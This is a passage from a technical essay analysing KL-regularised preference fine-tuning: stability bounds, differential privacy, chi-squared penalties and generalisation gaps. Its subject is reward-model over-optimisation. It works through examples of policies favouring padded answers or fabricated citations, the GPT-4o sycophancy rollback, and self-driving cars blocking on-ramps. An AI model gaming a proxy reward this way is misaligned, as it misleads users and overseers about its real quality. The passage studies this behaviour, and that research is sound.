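A total difference gives little information about rare responses. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the policy's total change may be only 0.002. A bound on the ratio of new to old probabilities is more informative, and *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides one. If the reward changes by at most Δ on every response, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2Δ/β). One factor of exp(Δ/β) comes from the response's own score, and the other from the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

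Their subject is differential privacy, a guarantee that an algorithm's output reveals little about any one person's data. The guarantee requires that changing one record hardly affects the probability of any output, which is itself a kind of stability. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to trace the effect of a single preference label through the reward model to the policy. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the vector of weights has length at most B. If n comparisons cover every direction in feature space well enough, flipping one label changes the probability of any response by at most a factor of

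exp[(2 + 2e^(2B)) · k · d / (nβ)],

where k is larger the worse the coverage. With B = 1, k = 1, 100 features, 100,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, the factor is about 1.18.

The product nβ plays the same role here as λn in the classical bound L²/(λn), so this is the closest parallel to uniform stability. But the parallel depends on the coverage condition. If the comparisons contain no information about some feature, one label may have a large effect on the estimated reward, and the theorem gives no finite bound at any β. The KL penalty limits how much the policy amplifies a change in the reward, but not how much the reward model changes when its data change.

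The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Zhang and colleagues show that an approximate optimum is enough if every response's log-probability is within e of its optimal value, but the exponent then grows by 2e. This condition is demanding for a language model because it applies to every possible response.

### Stability is not special to KL

Any strongly convex penalty on the policy would give a similar result. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that with any such penalty, the optimal policy is a Lipschitz function of the reward, meaning that the policy changes by at most a constant times the change in the reward.

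The KL penalty also keeps the probability of every response the reference can produce above zero. Its slope becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, so reducing a probability to zero is never optimal. *Smooth Learning with Hard Constraints via Legendre-Regularized Policies* (2026) studies penalties of this type for decisions such as allocating a limited resource. It proves that they give a single solution that varies smoothly with its inputs and stays strictly inside the permitted region, and that its conditions on the penalty are necessary for all of these properties to hold together. A squared penalty on the probabilities is strongly convex but lacks the steep slope. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) notes that it leads to sparse policies, which give some options a probability of exactly zero.

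### Where the likeness is exact

Researchers in inverse problems already treat KL divergence as a Tikhonov penalty. In a survey of problems whose solutions cannot be negative, such as reconstructing an image from a medical scan, Clason, Kaltenbacher and Resmerita (2018), in *Regularization of ill-posed problems with non-negative solutions*, describe "Tikhonov-Kullback-Leibler regularization". It minimises

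½‖Au − b‖² + α · KL(u‖u₀),

where u₀ is a prior guess and α is the penalty weight. *Higher order convergence rates for Bregman iterated variational regularization of inverse problems* (2017) likewise calls this a generalised Tikhonov method.

For densities that sum to 1, the survey's stability estimate for it and Pinsker's inequality imply that changing the data by δ changes the solution by at most 2δ/√α. Tikhonov's method has the same dependence on the square root of the weight. Preference fine-tuning has 1/β instead because its objective contains no squared misfit. The reward multiplies the probabilities, so all the objective's curvature comes from the penalty.

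For small departures from the reference, the two penalties agree more closely than a shared name suggests. Write the policy as the reference reweighted by exp(f), where f is a small number for each response. The density ratio is then roughly 1 + f − E_ref[f], and

KL(π‖π_ref) ≈ ½ · E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²] ≈ ½ · Var_ref(f).

The middle expression is a squared distance from the reference, with each response weighted by its probability under the reference. So for small f, the KL penalty is a Tikhonov penalty on the density ratio. The variance appears because multiplying the exponential reweighting's matrix of derivatives by a vector on both sides gives the variance of that vector, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) shows.

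At the optimum f = r̂/β, so the divergence should be about Var_ref(r̂)/(2β²). In the earlier example with a short answer A, a fuller answer B and a padded answer C, the variance of r̂ under the reference is 0.217. The approximation compares with the exact divergence as follows:

| β | Approximate KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 6.0 |

The approximation is good while the policy stays near the reference, but it gets worse as the policy moves away. By β = 0.25, when most of the policy's probability is on C, the approximation gives less than a third of the true divergence.

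There is also a version for the network's parameters. Let θ be the parameters of the reference policy and Δθ a small change to them. To first order, f is the dot product of Δθ with the gradient of log π_ref, and this product has mean zero under the reference. Substituting it into the variance gives

KL(π_{θ+Δθ}‖π_θ) ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of the gradient of log π_ref multiplied by its own transpose. A standard Tikhonov penalty would be λ‖Δθ‖², which charges the same for a step in any direction. F charges for a step according to how much it changes the model's outputs.

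The difference can be large. If a policy has two responses and one parameter, and the first response has probability π = σ(θ), then F is π(1 − π). This is 0.25 when the responses are equally likely and about 0.001 when the first has a probability of 0.999, so the penalty for the same small step in θ is about 250 times smaller in the second case. If the probability is σ(θ₁ + θ₂) instead, raising θ₁ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount leaves the penalty unchanged, since the outputs do not change. The penalty then doesn't determine a unique set of parameters, even though it determines a unique policy. The KL penalty therefore stabilises the policy's probabilities, whereas Tikhonov's penalty on the weights would hold the weights themselves near their starting point.

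### Where the likeness fails

Using the squared distance itself as the penalty, rather than as an approximation to the KL, gives β times the chi-squared divergence, ½ · E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²]. This is exactly a Tikhonov penalty on the density ratio, with λ = β/2 and a reference value of 1 for every response. Huang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a mix of this penalty and some KL. Their mixed penalty comes with a guarantee against over-optimisation when the data cover some good policy.

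To find the optimum, set the derivative with respect to each density ratio to zero. The result is

π(y)/π_ref(y) = max(0, 1 + (r̂(y) − c)/β),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio is a straight-line function of the reward until it reaches zero. Under the KL penalty, it is proportional to exp(r̂(y)/β).

Suppose that almost every response scores 0 under the reference, and that just two responses, each with a probability of one in a billion, score 0.5 and 1. They are so rare that the normalising constants hardly matter, and the density ratios are:

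| Reward | KL, β = 0.5 | Chi-squared, β = 0.5 | KL, β = 0.1 | Chi-squared, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2 | 148 | 6 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 3 | 22,026 | 11 |

At β = 0.5, the KL and chi-squared penalties give fairly similar results. At β = 0.1, the best-scoring response can become 2,000 times more common under the KL penalty than under the chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues prove the same contrast in general for their mixed penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the density ratio is at most of order 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty, but it can reach the order of exp(R/β) under KL alone.

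The cause is how heavily each divergence penalises moves towards rare responses. In the three-response example, moving all of the probability to C gives a KL divergence of 6.9 and a chi-squared divergence of about 500. If C were a thousand times rarer still, the KL divergence would only double, to 13.8, while the chi-squared divergence would rise to about 500,000. A plain squared distance between the probabilities would give the weakest protection. It would be about 1.58 in both cases, because it ignores how rare C was to begin with. How strongly a Tikhonov penalty makes a policy resist rare responses therefore depends on which quantity it squares.

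The example also separates stability from resistance to over-optimisation. The derivation of the Lipschitz bound works for the chi-squared penalty too, because the average squared difference between two density ratios is at least the square of the total difference between the policies. The bound that comes out is identical: ‖π − π′‖₁ ≤ ‖r − r′‖_∞/β. In the near-tie the two penalties also behave almost identically, moving the probability from 0.525 to 0.475. But consider what they do with the padded answer at β = 0.25, with the same true rewards as before (1, 2 and 0):

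| Penalty at β = 0.25 | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.004 | 0.091 | 0.905 | 3.81 | 0.19 |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 2.02 | 1.98 |

The same β may not be equally strong under the two penalties, but in this example no choice of β raises the average true reward above about 1.59 under the KL penalty. The example favours the chi-squared penalty because the rare response, C, is bad. If C's true reward matched its score of 4, the average true reward would be 3.81 for the KL policy and 2.02 for the chi-squared policy. In either case, the two penalties have the same stability bound but give very different results, so the bound cannot explain the difference.

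### Small errors, fixed β

Premise 1 is therefore true in a limited form. At a fixed β, small errors in the reward cause only small changes in the optimal policy's probabilities. Each of these restrictions matters for over-optimisation.

The bound does not cover changes in β, and in the three-response example a drop from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the probability of C from 29% to 71%. In inverse problems, the analyst often knows roughly how noisy the measurements are, which gives a principled way to choose the weight. Clason and colleagues describe rules under which the solution converges to the truth because α shrinks along with the noise level δ, but slowly enough that δ²/α also goes to zero. If α is proportional to δ, and the truth is related to the prior guess in a suitable way, the error shrinks in proportion to √δ. Lowering β in fine-tuning has no comparable justification unless the reward model's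 errors are also shrinking on the responses that the policy may move towards. In the example, the reward model is wrong about C by 4 points, and lowering β shifts probability towards C.

An error of that size also makes the bound uninformative. The reward model is right about A and B and 4 points too high on C, so half the spread of its errors is 2, and the bound is 2/β. The total difference between two policies cannot exceed 2, so the bound rules out nothing when β is 1 or below. At β = 0.25, the optimal policies for the proxy and the true reward differ by 1.81, nearly the maximum. The bound guarantees a small difference only if the reward model is accurate to within a fraction of β on every possible response, including responses unlike any that labellers have seen.

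*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related objection that training with a KL penalty still maximises a faulty proxy, only over a smaller set of policies. The paper calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the reward. It argues for correcting the reward itself, and notes that Hu and colleagues used rule-based rewards and no KL penalty to train models to reason.

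Finally, a policy can become more stable as it over-optimises. The rate at which a response's probability π changes with its own reward is π(1 − π)/β, which is small both when the response is rare and when it has nearly all of the probability. Raising the proxy reward of C by 0.1 increases its probability by about 0.001 at β = 1 and by about 0.07 at β = 0.35, where C is becoming as likely as B. At β = 0.1, the increase is less than 0.000001. The policy then gives C, the worthless answer, more than 99.9999% of the time, and small errors in the reward have no practical effect on it.

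## Which generalisation gap a stability bound controls

Premise 2 is that stability bounds a generalisation gap. Whether this helps with over-optimisation depends on which gap it is. Preference fine-tuning uses a set of comparisons to train the reward model and a set of prompts to train the policy. Replacing a comparison changes the reward model and, through it, the policy, whereas replacing a prompt changes only the policy. Stability to one kind of replacement is therefore a different property from stability to the other, and it bounds a different gap.

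### Replacing a training prompt

Take the reward r as fixed. The policy's performance on a prompt x is its penalised reward,

f_π(x) = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The gap is the difference between the average of f over the n training prompts and its average over all prompts users might send. A large gap would mean the policy had learned to do well specifically on the training prompts.

If the policy could be any distribution at all, the prompts would not affect one another, because the best policy for each prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt. They interact in a real model because one set of parameters serves them all. Li and colleagues analyse a simple version of this. They assume that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = ⟨θ\*, φ(x, y)⟩, where φ(x, y) is a list of d known features and θ\* holds their true weights. The policy comes from the Boltzmann class,

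π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩.

The class contains the reference policy, at θ = 0, and the optimal policy, at θ = θ\*. Li and colleagues set the KL weight to 1, since dividing the objective by β only rescales the reward. Their learner has access to the true reward, so the setting has no preference labels or reward model.

Let J_S(θ) be the average of f over the training prompts. Its gradient has a simple form:

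∇J_S(θ) = V_S(θ)(θ\* − θ).

V_S(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features of the policy's own responses, averaged over the training prompts. The gradient is zero at θ\* whichever prompts are sampled, unlike in the earlier coin example, where each sample of tosses had its own best prediction. Li and colleagues prove that every point with zero gradient is a global maximum of J_S, and that the policy at any such point matches the true optimum on every training prompt. This result replaces the strong convexity that the classical proof needs.

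So the learner can go wrong only in directions that the training prompts do not cover. Suppose the first feature records whether an answer is correct, the second records whether it is polite, and the true weights are (1, 1). If the responses to every training prompt differ only in correctness, gradient ascent from the reference leaves the second weight unchanged and ends at (1, 0). On a new prompt whose responses differ only in politeness, this policy behaves exactly like the reference.

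With enough training, adding a single politeness prompt to the training set recovers both weights. If another correctness prompt replaces it, the second weight returns to 0, which lowers f by 0.12 on a politeness prompt with two responses that are equally likely under the reference. The drop is the same with a hundred training prompts or a million, so the learner is not uniformly stable.

Li and colleagues exclude such cases with a feature-coverage assumption, which requires every feature vector to equal V_S·b plus a remainder whose length shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. As stated, this applies to every training set, including one that repeats the same prompt n times, and few realistic problems would satisfy it. An assumption about typical training sets would be more plausible, but it would no longer imply uniform stability, which is a worst-case property. The proof also assumes that the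 features of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses.

### The 1/√n bound

Under these assumptions, replacing one prompt changes f at any prompt by at most

ε_stab ≤ Γ/n + 2RC · √(Γ/n).

C is the maximum length of a feature vector, and R is three times the maximum length of θ\*. Γ is larger when the training prompts cover some directions only weakly. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. One swap moves the policy by a KL divergence of order 1/n, which can mean a total difference in probabilities of order 1/√n. The generalisation gap and the policy's shortfall from the best policy are then also of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. The classical bound L²/(λn) shrinks faster.

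Li and colleagues call this rate dimension-free because d does not appear in it, but the dimension still affects it through Γ. If the training prompts cover m directions, the smallest positive eigenvalue of V_S is at most C²/m, so Γ is at least 8RCm and the bound on the effect of a swap is at least 8RC·m/n. But f always lies between −3RC and 3RC, so no swap can change it by more than 6RC. The bound is therefore informative only when the prompts clearly outnumber the directions they cover.

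The simulations do not reach that range. Li and colleagues drew between 7 and 22 training prompts, with features confined to 24 dimensions in one setting and 32 in the other, and measured the shortfall on 15,000 new prompts. It fell as 1/√n, as predicted. But with so few prompts, each one can add a new feature direction, so the theorem's bound exceeds the largest possible change. The simulations support the rate, but the theorem does not explain why it appears at these sample sizes.

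The paper has a separate theorem for prompts that cover every direction. With enough prompts, θ\* is the only point with zero gradient, so the learner recovers the true weights exactly. The number the theorem requires is very conservative. Li and colleagues simulated 20 directions, one of them rare, and counted how often a sample included them all. If the rare direction appears in 1% of prompts, a sample of 300 includes it about 95% of the time, but the theorem requires more than 100 million.

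### More training, more stability

Real training stops before it reaches an exact optimum, so Li and colleagues extend the result to gradient ascent. They run T steps and use the parameters with the smallest gradient. The shortfall is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2), again ignoring logarithmic factors, so matching the exact optimum's rate takes about n² steps. For stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one random prompt per step, the first term becomes T^(−1/8) and the number of steps rises to about n⁴. With 10,000 prompts, gradient ascent needs about 100 million steps and the stochastic version about 10¹⁶.

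In both cases, longer training makes the learner more stable. Li and colleagues contrast this with a 2016 result for non-convex problems in general, where more steps make the stability bound worse. In their simulations with 7 or 10 prompts in 14 dimensions, the shortfall shrank as training went on, consistent with the theory. This is the reverse of over-optimisation because their learner optimises the true reward.

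Setting the KL weight β to 1 also hides how much the result depends on β. In their units, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 multiplies every reward by ten. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and differ by 1 in reward, the variance of the optimal policy's choice between them, p(1 − p), is 0.20 at β = 1 and 0.000045 at β = 0.1. Such variances determine the eigenvalues of V_S, which appear in the denominator of Γ, so a small β can make the bound thousands of times larger. The KL penalty does help with stability across prompts, but the 1/√n rate does not show by how much.

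These guarantees don't account for errors in the reward. The proof still works if a linear proxy r̂ replaces the true reward, provided developers fixed r̂ before drawing the prompts. The theorem then guarantees that a policy with a high penalised proxy reward on the training prompts will also have one on new prompts. An over-optimised policy that pads every answer, as in the earlier example, can meet that guarantee. Li and colleagues warn that applying their guarantees without allowing for a misspecified reward could lead people to underestimate alignment errors. They add that a stable algorithm will carry any biases in its training data into the deployed model.

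### Replacing a preference label

Labels are closer to the source of over-optimisation, since the reward model's errors come from the labels or from a lack of them. Zhang and colleagues limit the factor by which flipping one label can change the probability of any response. When that factor is at most e^ε, a sampled response is ε-differentially private.

Privacy researchers often achieve this with the exponential mechanism, which picks an output y with probability proportional to exp(ε·u(y)/(2Δ)). Here u(y) is the usefulness of the output, and Δ is the most that one record can change it. The optimal policy under the KL penalty has the same form, with r̂ as the usefulness and an extra factor of π_ref, which does not depend on the labels. Matching ε/(2Δ) with 1/β gives the privacy level behind the earlier bound:

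ε = 2Δ/β.

With good coverage, ε is of order 1/(nβ) for a preference label. It is about 0.17 in the earlier example with 100 features and 100,000 comparisons, and the same with 10 features and 10,000 comparisons. Working through their proof gives about twice that value, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figure.

This kind of stability implies generalisation by the same exchange of names as before. Let g(y, z) be a score between 0 and 1 for how well a response y agrees with a label z. For example, g could be 1 when the response is long and the labeller chose the longer answer, or when both are short. Let y be a response from the policy trained on labels z₁, …, zₙ, and let y′ be a response from the policy trained after a fresh label z′ on the same pair replaces zᵢ. Then

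E[g(y, zᵢ)] ≤ e^ε · E[g(y′, zᵢ)] = e^ε · E[g(y, z′)].

The inequality is the definition of privacy, and the equality holds because zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution. The policy's agreement with the labels it learned from therefore exceeds its agreement with fresh labels by at most e^ε − 1. The bound is about 0.18 at ε = 0.17, and about 0.017 with ten times as many comparisons. Privacy is stricter than uniform stability in one respect, because it limits the change in the average of every such score, whereas uniform stability limits the change for one chosen loss.

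The fresh labels in this argument are for the same pairs of responses. Zhang and colleagues also bound the effect of adding or removing a whole comparison, which is of the same order if the policy has no separate penalty for uncertainty. This extends the guarantee to new pairs, but only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones.

Their guarantee is for a single sampled response. If the policy generates T responses, the privacy levels add up, so 100 responses at ε = 0.17 have a combined level of 17, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 24 million. A sharper rule that allows a small probability of failure, here 1 in 100,000, still gives a combined level of about 11. Other private methods for preference fine-tuning add noise during training to make the policy itself private, so anyone can then sample from it without limit. However, the noise tends to make the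 policy worse.

For generalisation, the loss is smaller than it appears from these numbers. The policy's average reward depends only on the probability of each individual response, so sampling more responses does not widen the gap in that average. The loss matters for quantities that depend on many responses together, such as the score of the best of 100.

Coverage is the more serious limit. Zhang and colleagues also treat a simpler problem, in which the estimated reward of each option is the average of its past ratings. If ratings run from 0 to R and an option has N of them, their bound on the effect of one rating is 2R/(N − 1). With two ratings, the bound is twice the whole range. To get a guarantee when some options have few ratings, they subtract a penalty proportional to 1/√N from each estimate, so that the policy rarely picks such options. The KL penalty makes no such adjustment, because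 it depends on how likely a response is under the reference and not on how many labels it has.

### When stability does limit over-optimisation

The whole argument from stability works when n raters each score every possible response to a prompt, and their scores lie between −M and M, are independent across raters, and have the true reward as their expected value for each response. Let r̂ be the average score over the n raters. It is right on average for any response fixed in advance, but too high on average for the policy's own responses, because the policy favours responses that the raters happened to overrate.

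The amount by which r̂ overstates the policy's true reward is a generalisation gap, with raters as the examples. By the exchange of names, it equals the average effect of replacing one rater. A replacement changes r̂ by at most 2M/n on any response, so by the earlier bound it changes the policy's probabilities by at most 2M/(nβ) in total. The overstatement is therefore at most

2M²/(nβ).

Here all three premises hold, and a larger β tightens the bound.

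The result depends on the raters' errors averaging out. In the table, two responses both have a true reward of 0 and are equally likely under the reference. In the first two columns, each rater independently gives each response +1 or −1 at random. The last column has so many raters that random errors vanish, but all of them overrate the second response by 0.5, perhaps because it is longer. Each entry shows how much r̂ overstates the policy's true reward on average.

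| Penalty | Random errors, 100 raters | Random errors, 10,000 raters | Shared error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 0.0056 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.31 |

With random errors, the penalty works as the stability argument predicts. With the shared error, replacing one rater has almost no effect on the policy in the last column, so its generalisation gap is practically zero, yet the overstatement is large. At β = 1 the penalty reduces the overstatement from 0.50 to 0.31, but only because the policy stays near the reference, whose overstatement is 0.25. The reduction would be the same if the policy had never learned from a sample.

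A real reward model has both kinds of error. Part of the difference between its score and the true reward comes from the particular comparisons it was trained on, and part would remain if the score were averaged over all the samples developers might have drawn. Stability bounds only the first part. Real data are also much sparser than in the example. Labellers compare only a few responses per prompt, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest, including the policy's own outputs.

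### Is over-optimisation a kind of overfitting?

Researchers disagree about this, partly because they disagree about which errors the word "overfitting" should cover. Huang and colleagues separate overfitting from over-optimisation because over-optimisation concerns responses that nobody labelled. They point out that collecting new feedback during training reduces over-optimisation. If they are right, premise 2 may be true but concerns the wrong gap, since it compares old labels with new labels on the same kind of responses.

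Yet sample size still matters in Huang and colleagues' account. They argue that over-optimisation happens because algorithms use the data badly, rather than because the data contain too little information. But in their theory, an algorithm needs more comparisons as coverage gets worse, so poor coverage magnifies sampling error.

Gao and colleagues instead regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the real goal includes performance on new cases. On this view, premise 2 deals with only one of the ways a proxy can fail.

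Gao and colleagues' analysis suggests that noise in the proxy does not cause the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. Selecting responses with a proxy score one point higher then raises the average true reward by Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points. If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises by half a point on average. More noise shrinks this gain but never makes it negative. Because the gold reward did eventually fall in their experiments, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

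Their experiment also supports this. The gold model always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the better one, and the proxies still over-optimised, so over-optimisation does not require noisy labels. However, the proxies still depended on which pairs were sampled, and the argument about noise assumes that the noise is equally large for every response. If common responses are good and scored accurately, while rare ones are bad and scored erratically, the highest scores will go to rare responses whose scores are too high by chance. Optimising the proxy can then lower the true reward through sampling error alone. A single comparison can also have a large effect on the scores of those rare responses, so the stability bound would be weak for the responses where it matters.

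In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. This fits the view that sampling error matters, but it fits Huang and colleagues' view equally well, because a larger sample also covers more kinds of response.

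A more direct test is to train two reward models on separate halves of the data. *Lecture 9*, a set of course slides by Lambert, describes such an experiment at Anthropic in 2022. The researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter preference models, optimised a policy against one and scored it with both. A difference between the scores reveals errors that come from the particular half of the data, which are the errors that stability limits. Mistakes that both models make do not show up in this difference.

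In the same slides, Lambert sharpens his earlier distinction and says that over-optimisation "isn't a generalization problem". This is too strong in general, because his slides also list a reward model that overfits its training set among the causes, but it fits his main example well. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised and agreed with users to an extreme degree, and withdrew it three days later. Part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline tests looked good, and users preferred the new version in a comparison, although some expert testers said it felt off. The model had learned what pleases people in the moment, and this carried over to new users and new prompts.

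## Reward-model error on the policy's own outputs

Premise 3 is that over-optimisation is a generalisation gap. If so, a policy with almost no gap should earn about as much true reward as proxy reward. A single rare, flawed response can make this prediction fail, and it also shows how the KL penalty limits the damage.

### A rare flaw

Suppose the reference policy gives a flawed response with probability 0.0001, or once in 10,000 replies. It might be an answer that confidently cites a source that does not exist. The reward model scores it 1, but its true reward is −1. Every other response has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the flawed response by exp(1/β), with these results:

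| β | Probability of the flawed response | KL(π‖π_ref) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | −0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 0.015 | −0.015 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 5.7 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.05 | 99.998% | 9.2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Now suppose that replacing one preference label changes the reward model's score for any response by at most 0.001. This is plausible if the flawed response scores highly because of a broad pattern that thousands of comparisons support, such as labellers' preference for confident answers. The earlier bound, ‖π − π′‖₁ ≤ ‖r − r′‖_∞/β, then limits the total change in the policy at β = 0.1 to 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. The probability of the flawed response changes by at most 0.005, so it stays near 69% whichever label the developers replace.

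If every prompt behaves like this one, the generalisation gap across prompts is zero, as it was for the padded answer. The policy is stable but gives a bad answer more than two thirds of the time.

### Three sources of error

Tang and colleagues separate the error that stability might limit from the error in this example. In their analysis, a developer evaluates a policy on n prompts with K responses to each. The developer averages the proxy reward minus β times the log density ratio, after clipping that logarithm to lie between −τ and τ so that a few extreme responses do not dominate the estimate. The developer would really like to know the exact objective over all prompts, with the true reward in place of the proxy. The difference between the two numbers is at most the sum of three errors:

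| Error | Cause | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Finitely many prompts and responses | (1 + 2βτ) · [√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))], with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Reward-shift error | The proxy differs from the true reward on the policy's responses | Coverage coefficient × root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution |
| KL-clipping error | The clipped penalty differs from the exact one | β × the average amount that clipping removes from the log density ratio |

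The sampling bound loosens as β grows, whereas the classical stability bound L²/(λn) tightens as its penalty weight λ grows. The penalty is part of what the developer is estimating, and it can range from −βτ to βτ, so a larger β makes the estimate noisier. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.07 at β = 0.1 and 0.47 at β = 1.

These figures assume that the developer fixed the policy before drawing the evaluation prompts. Tang and colleagues also cover the case where the policy is chosen after seeing the results. Picking the best of M saved versions adds log M to the logarithm under each square root and slightly changes the constants. For 20 versions, the bound at β = 0.1 rises from 0.07 to 0.09. Their general version replaces log M with a KL divergence between two distributions over the network's parameters, but this divergence is unrelated to the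 KL penalty.

The KL-clipping error does not shrink as the developer uses more prompts. In the example at β = 0.1, the flawed response has a log density ratio of 8.8, so clipping at τ = 10 changes nothing, but clipping at τ = 5 causes an error of 0.26. Tang and colleagues recommend a threshold that clips only the most extreme responses, about 4.4% of all responses for the sample sizes above, and a smaller share as the evaluation grows.

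Clipping could do more harm during training. With τ = 5, the penalty on a response stops rising once the response is about 148 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. A policy that maximised the clipped objective at β = 0.1 would give the flawed response more than 99% of the time, compared with 69% under the exact penalty.

### Where the KL term cancels

The reward-shift error is the difference between two versions of the objective for the same policy, one with r̂ and one with r\*. Both subtract the same β · KL(π‖π_ref), so the penalty cancels:

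J_r̂(π) − J_r\*(π) = E_π[r̂ − r\*].

The remaining term is the reward model's average error on the policy's own responses. This error does not depend on β for a given policy, so β affects it only by changing which policy training produces.

The example shows how differently the errors behave. The sample sizes are the same as before, and with τ = 10 the clipping error is zero in every row:

| β | Sampling bound | Reward-shift bound | Actual reward-shift error |
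|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.020 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 improves the sampling bound but makes the reward-shift error more than 2,000 times larger. A developer who checked only how precisely the evaluation measured the objective would miss this increase.

### Bounding the error by coverage

To bound the reward-shift error, one needs to relate the policy's responses to those that the reward model learned from. Such a step is called a change of measure. Let e = r̂ − r\* be the error on a response and w = π/π_ref its density ratio. Weighting each response by w turns an average under the reference into an average under the policy:

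E_π[e] = E_ref[w · e].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values:

|E_π[e]| ≤ √E_ref[w²] · √E_ref[e²].

The coverage coefficient, √E_ref[w²], equals 1 when the policy matches the reference and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference rarely gives. With the chi-squared divergence as defined earlier, it equals √(1 + 2χ²), so a chi-squared penalty would limit it directly.

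In the example, the root-mean-square error under the reference is √(0.0001 × 2²) = 0.02, which looks excellent. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the flawed response 6,878 times as often as the reference does, and the coverage coefficient is 68.8. Multiplying this coefficient by the root-mean-square error gives 1.38. The policy's actual average error is 2 × 0.688, which is also 1.38, and the two results differ only in the fifth decimal place.

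This worst-case bound is close to the actual value in the example because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is exact when the density ratio is proportional to the error, and nearly all of both comes from the same response. Optimising a proxy pushes the two towards proportionality, because the policy gives more weight to responses with high proxy scores, including those whose scores are high by mistake. By contrast, at β = 1 the policy has hardly moved, and the bound is about 37 times too large.

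Tang and colleagues show that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. The KL penalty affects only the factor for responses. If programming questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 10% of what users send, the factor for prompts is 1.35 even when the policy equals the reference.

The root-mean-square error is also hard to measure because it depends on the true reward, which preference labels do not reveal. Direct grading would not help much with a rare flaw. If experts gave the true reward of 1,000 responses sampled from the reference policy, there would be a 90% chance that the sample did not include the flawed response, in which case the measured error would be zero.

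### A proxy can be good on average and bad where it matters

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this difference between common and rare behaviour to define reward hacking. The definition requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, which corresponds to the reference policy here. The proxy can be wrong by any amount in states the base policy rarely reaches. One of the paper's test cases is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. In ordinary driving, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. Self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left other cars stuck on the ramps.

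The paper proves a lower bound on the true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference, and measure each gain over the reference in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · E_ref[(w − 1)²])].

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it, and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the remainder. The theorem needs a positive correlation, so it does not cover the rare-flaw example, where proxy and true reward always move in opposite directions. It does cover the earlier three-response example, where the correlation is 0.96:

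| β | Average true reward guaranteed | Actual average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The theorem guarantees an improvement at β = 1, but at β = 0.25 the drift term outweighs the gain in proxy reward, and the true reward collapses.

To use the bound, a developer would have to know ρ. The padded answer has a probability of 0.001, so a sample of 500 responses from the reference would miss it about 61% of the time. In those cases the measured correlation would be 1, because the proxy is exactly right about A and B, and the formula would imply that more optimisation is always better.

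### Bounding the error by the KL divergence

The penalty limits the KL divergence, not the coverage coefficient. A formula by Donsker and Varadhan gives a different change of measure that uses the KL divergence itself. The formula's proof uses the same device as the derivation of the optimal policy.

Let ē be the average error under the reference. For any positive number s, define a distribution g by reweighting the reference in proportion to exp(s(e − ē)). Writing out the divergence of the policy from g gives

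KL(π‖g) = KL(π‖π_ref) − s · (E_π[e] − ē) + log E_ref[exp(s(e − ē))].

A KL divergence is never negative, so rearranging yields

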